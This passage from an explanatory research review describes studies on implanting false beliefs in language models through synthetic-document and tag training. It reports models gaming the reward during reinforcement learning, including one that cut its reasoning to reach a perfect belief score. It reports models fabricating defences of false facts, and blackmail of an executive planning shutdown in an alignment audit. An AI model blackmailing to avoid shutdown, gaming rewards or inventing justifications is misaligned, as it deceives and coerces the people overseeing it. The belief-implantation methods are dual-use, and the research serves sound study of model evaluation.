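It also remained difficult to train models to believe egregiously false claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Models acted on false facts more often when the tag presented those facts as a narrative, which agrees with the earlier findings on coherent passages.

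In the push-back test, a user asked about a fact, then questioned the answer and finally claimed that authoritative references said the opposite. In one run with 80 facts, the original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the tag-trained model. Models fine-tuned on a single fact resisted the push-back better. The tag-trained model sometimes made up an explanation to defend the false fact. When told that Microsoft's first office was in Albuquerque in 1975, a version based on Llama called this an early operational location and repeated the false claim that the company was founded in Seattle in 1978.

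### Looking for the word "false" inside the model

A model could act on a fact while still representing it as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that estimates which words the activations in a model's middle layers push it towards. At each position, they counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. This table gives the average count just after the model reads the fact in the tag.

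| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | Other models' false facts | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |

The tag-trained model showed almost no sign of treating the false facts as false. But this doesn't show that the model believed them, because it might have learned to stop assessing anything inside the tag. A second comparison leaves that possibility open. The trained models scored 0.31 to 0.34 on plainly false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, and close to zero on the same statements inside the tag.

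Under push-back, the tag-trained model was also no more likely to abandon facts with more falsity words (a correlation of 0.03).

### Training against the test

To stop the model from citing its tag, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning. A second AI read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the model acted on the fact without naming the tag or system prompt as its source. The model then cited its tag less often, and on some evaluations it caught up with models trained by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. When challenged, it maintained the false fact in 55% of conversations instead of 47%.

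The reward is almost the same as the main measure of success, so a higher score is weaker evidence of belief than it was before. The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have learned not to mention the tag. Earlier attempts had gone wrong, including one in which the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by cutting its reasoning to almost nothing.

The falsity words offer some independent evidence, since the reward didn't depend on them. They also became more informative after reinforcement learning, when facts with more of these words collapsed more often under push-back (correlation −0.37).

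The practical test was an *alignment audit*, which looks for harmful behaviour in a staged situation. A model handling a company's email finds messages showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Researchers then check whether it blackmails the executive over the affair. If a tag could convince the model that the situation was real, auditors could be more confident that its behaviour wasn't a response to being tested.

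The tag made no clear difference. The trained Qwen3.6-27B used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag contained a sentence stating that the deployment was real. It used blackmail in 13 runs when the same sentence was in the system prompt, and in 20 when it was in the user's message. The experiment had little room to succeed because, at baseline, only 5 of the trained model's 120 runs contained a claim that it was being tested.

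### When invented things start to seem real

Training on documents about things that don't exist can make a model more likely to treat other nonexistent things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift*. They used synthetic documents to give models unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, and then asked the real-or-fictional question described earlier about unrelated names. After training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The probability it gave for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

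In Sutradhar and Roger's study, fine-tuning on a single false fact raised the average probability the model assigned to a made-up name being real from 0.008 to 0.343. With tag training it rose only to 0.116. None of the training made the models less likely to treat real names as real.

Someone with a 2035 document might welcome the drift, because a company founded in 2030 would no longer sound invented. But the drift would also make it harder for the model to tell a company in a novel from one in a news report. Names would then be weaker evidence of whether a document is genuine, and the model would get worse at judging this.

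Nutter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, the masked marker from the original pipeline, lowered belief in made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the models' trained habits.

The second remedy, which they call *grafting*, transfers the installed belief between versions of a model. The researchers train on the synthetic documents using the base model, record how much each weight changes, and add those changes to the chat model. With θ for a model's weights and Δ for the recorded changes:

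$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side represents a base model trained on the documents, with the chat model's existing training added on top. This approximates training on the documents before the assistant training, without repeating the assistant training.

The table gives averages over four trained habits. Separation is the gap between real and made-up names on the real-or-fictional question, in percentage points. The last column is a grader's score, out of 100, for how strongly the model showed the habit.

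| Model | Training | Separation | Habit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | On the chat model | 31.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 69.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 78.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | On the chat model | 22.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 66.1 | 42.5 |

Grafting preserved much of the distinction, though on Llama it installed a much weaker habit. The researchers also compared the two methods on five false facts in Qwen3-14B, stopping direct training early so that both produced about the same level of belief. Grafting still kept a separation of 80.5 points, compared with 60.3 for direct training.

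Grafting helped less in other tests. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, it avoided only 37% of the drift. When the researchers trained a base model on the documents and then gave it a modest amount of assistant training, it showed almost no drift, and grafting only partly matched that result. They suspect most of the damage comes from disturbing the assistant training, since changes learned on any checkpoint after that training began caused far more drift.

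### What this offers for a 2035 article

These studies implanted claims about the present, the past, or events soon after a training cutoff, but none about 2035. The tag experiment used small models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The studies also tested chat models by giving them questions and tasks, not documents to continue. A prompt writer would be most interested in a base model trained on the synthetic documents, but the grafting study produced one only as an intermediate step.

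Even a model that fully accepted the premise would have to guess the electrolyte. In the tag experiment, one tag-trained model was given an invented economic theorem from 1929 and added a handbook that adopted it in 1931 and an American recovery that confirmed it. These details resemble the synthetic documents, in which an AI wrote confident support for a false premise. Just as a model that reads a document as fiction predicts what a novelist would write, a model trained this way may predict what that AI would write about a 2035 battery instead of what battery researchers would find.

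The developer also has to decide what the synthetic documents say about the cell. If the universe context names an electrolyte, the model will probably repeat it. If thousands of documents praise the battery without saying what is in it, the model may learn that such documents leave this out, much as it might learn to predict a filter.

For a single article, a careful prompt is therefore the better first attempt. Training makes more sense when someone needs many documents from the same altered world and can describe its premise in full without giving away the answer they want.
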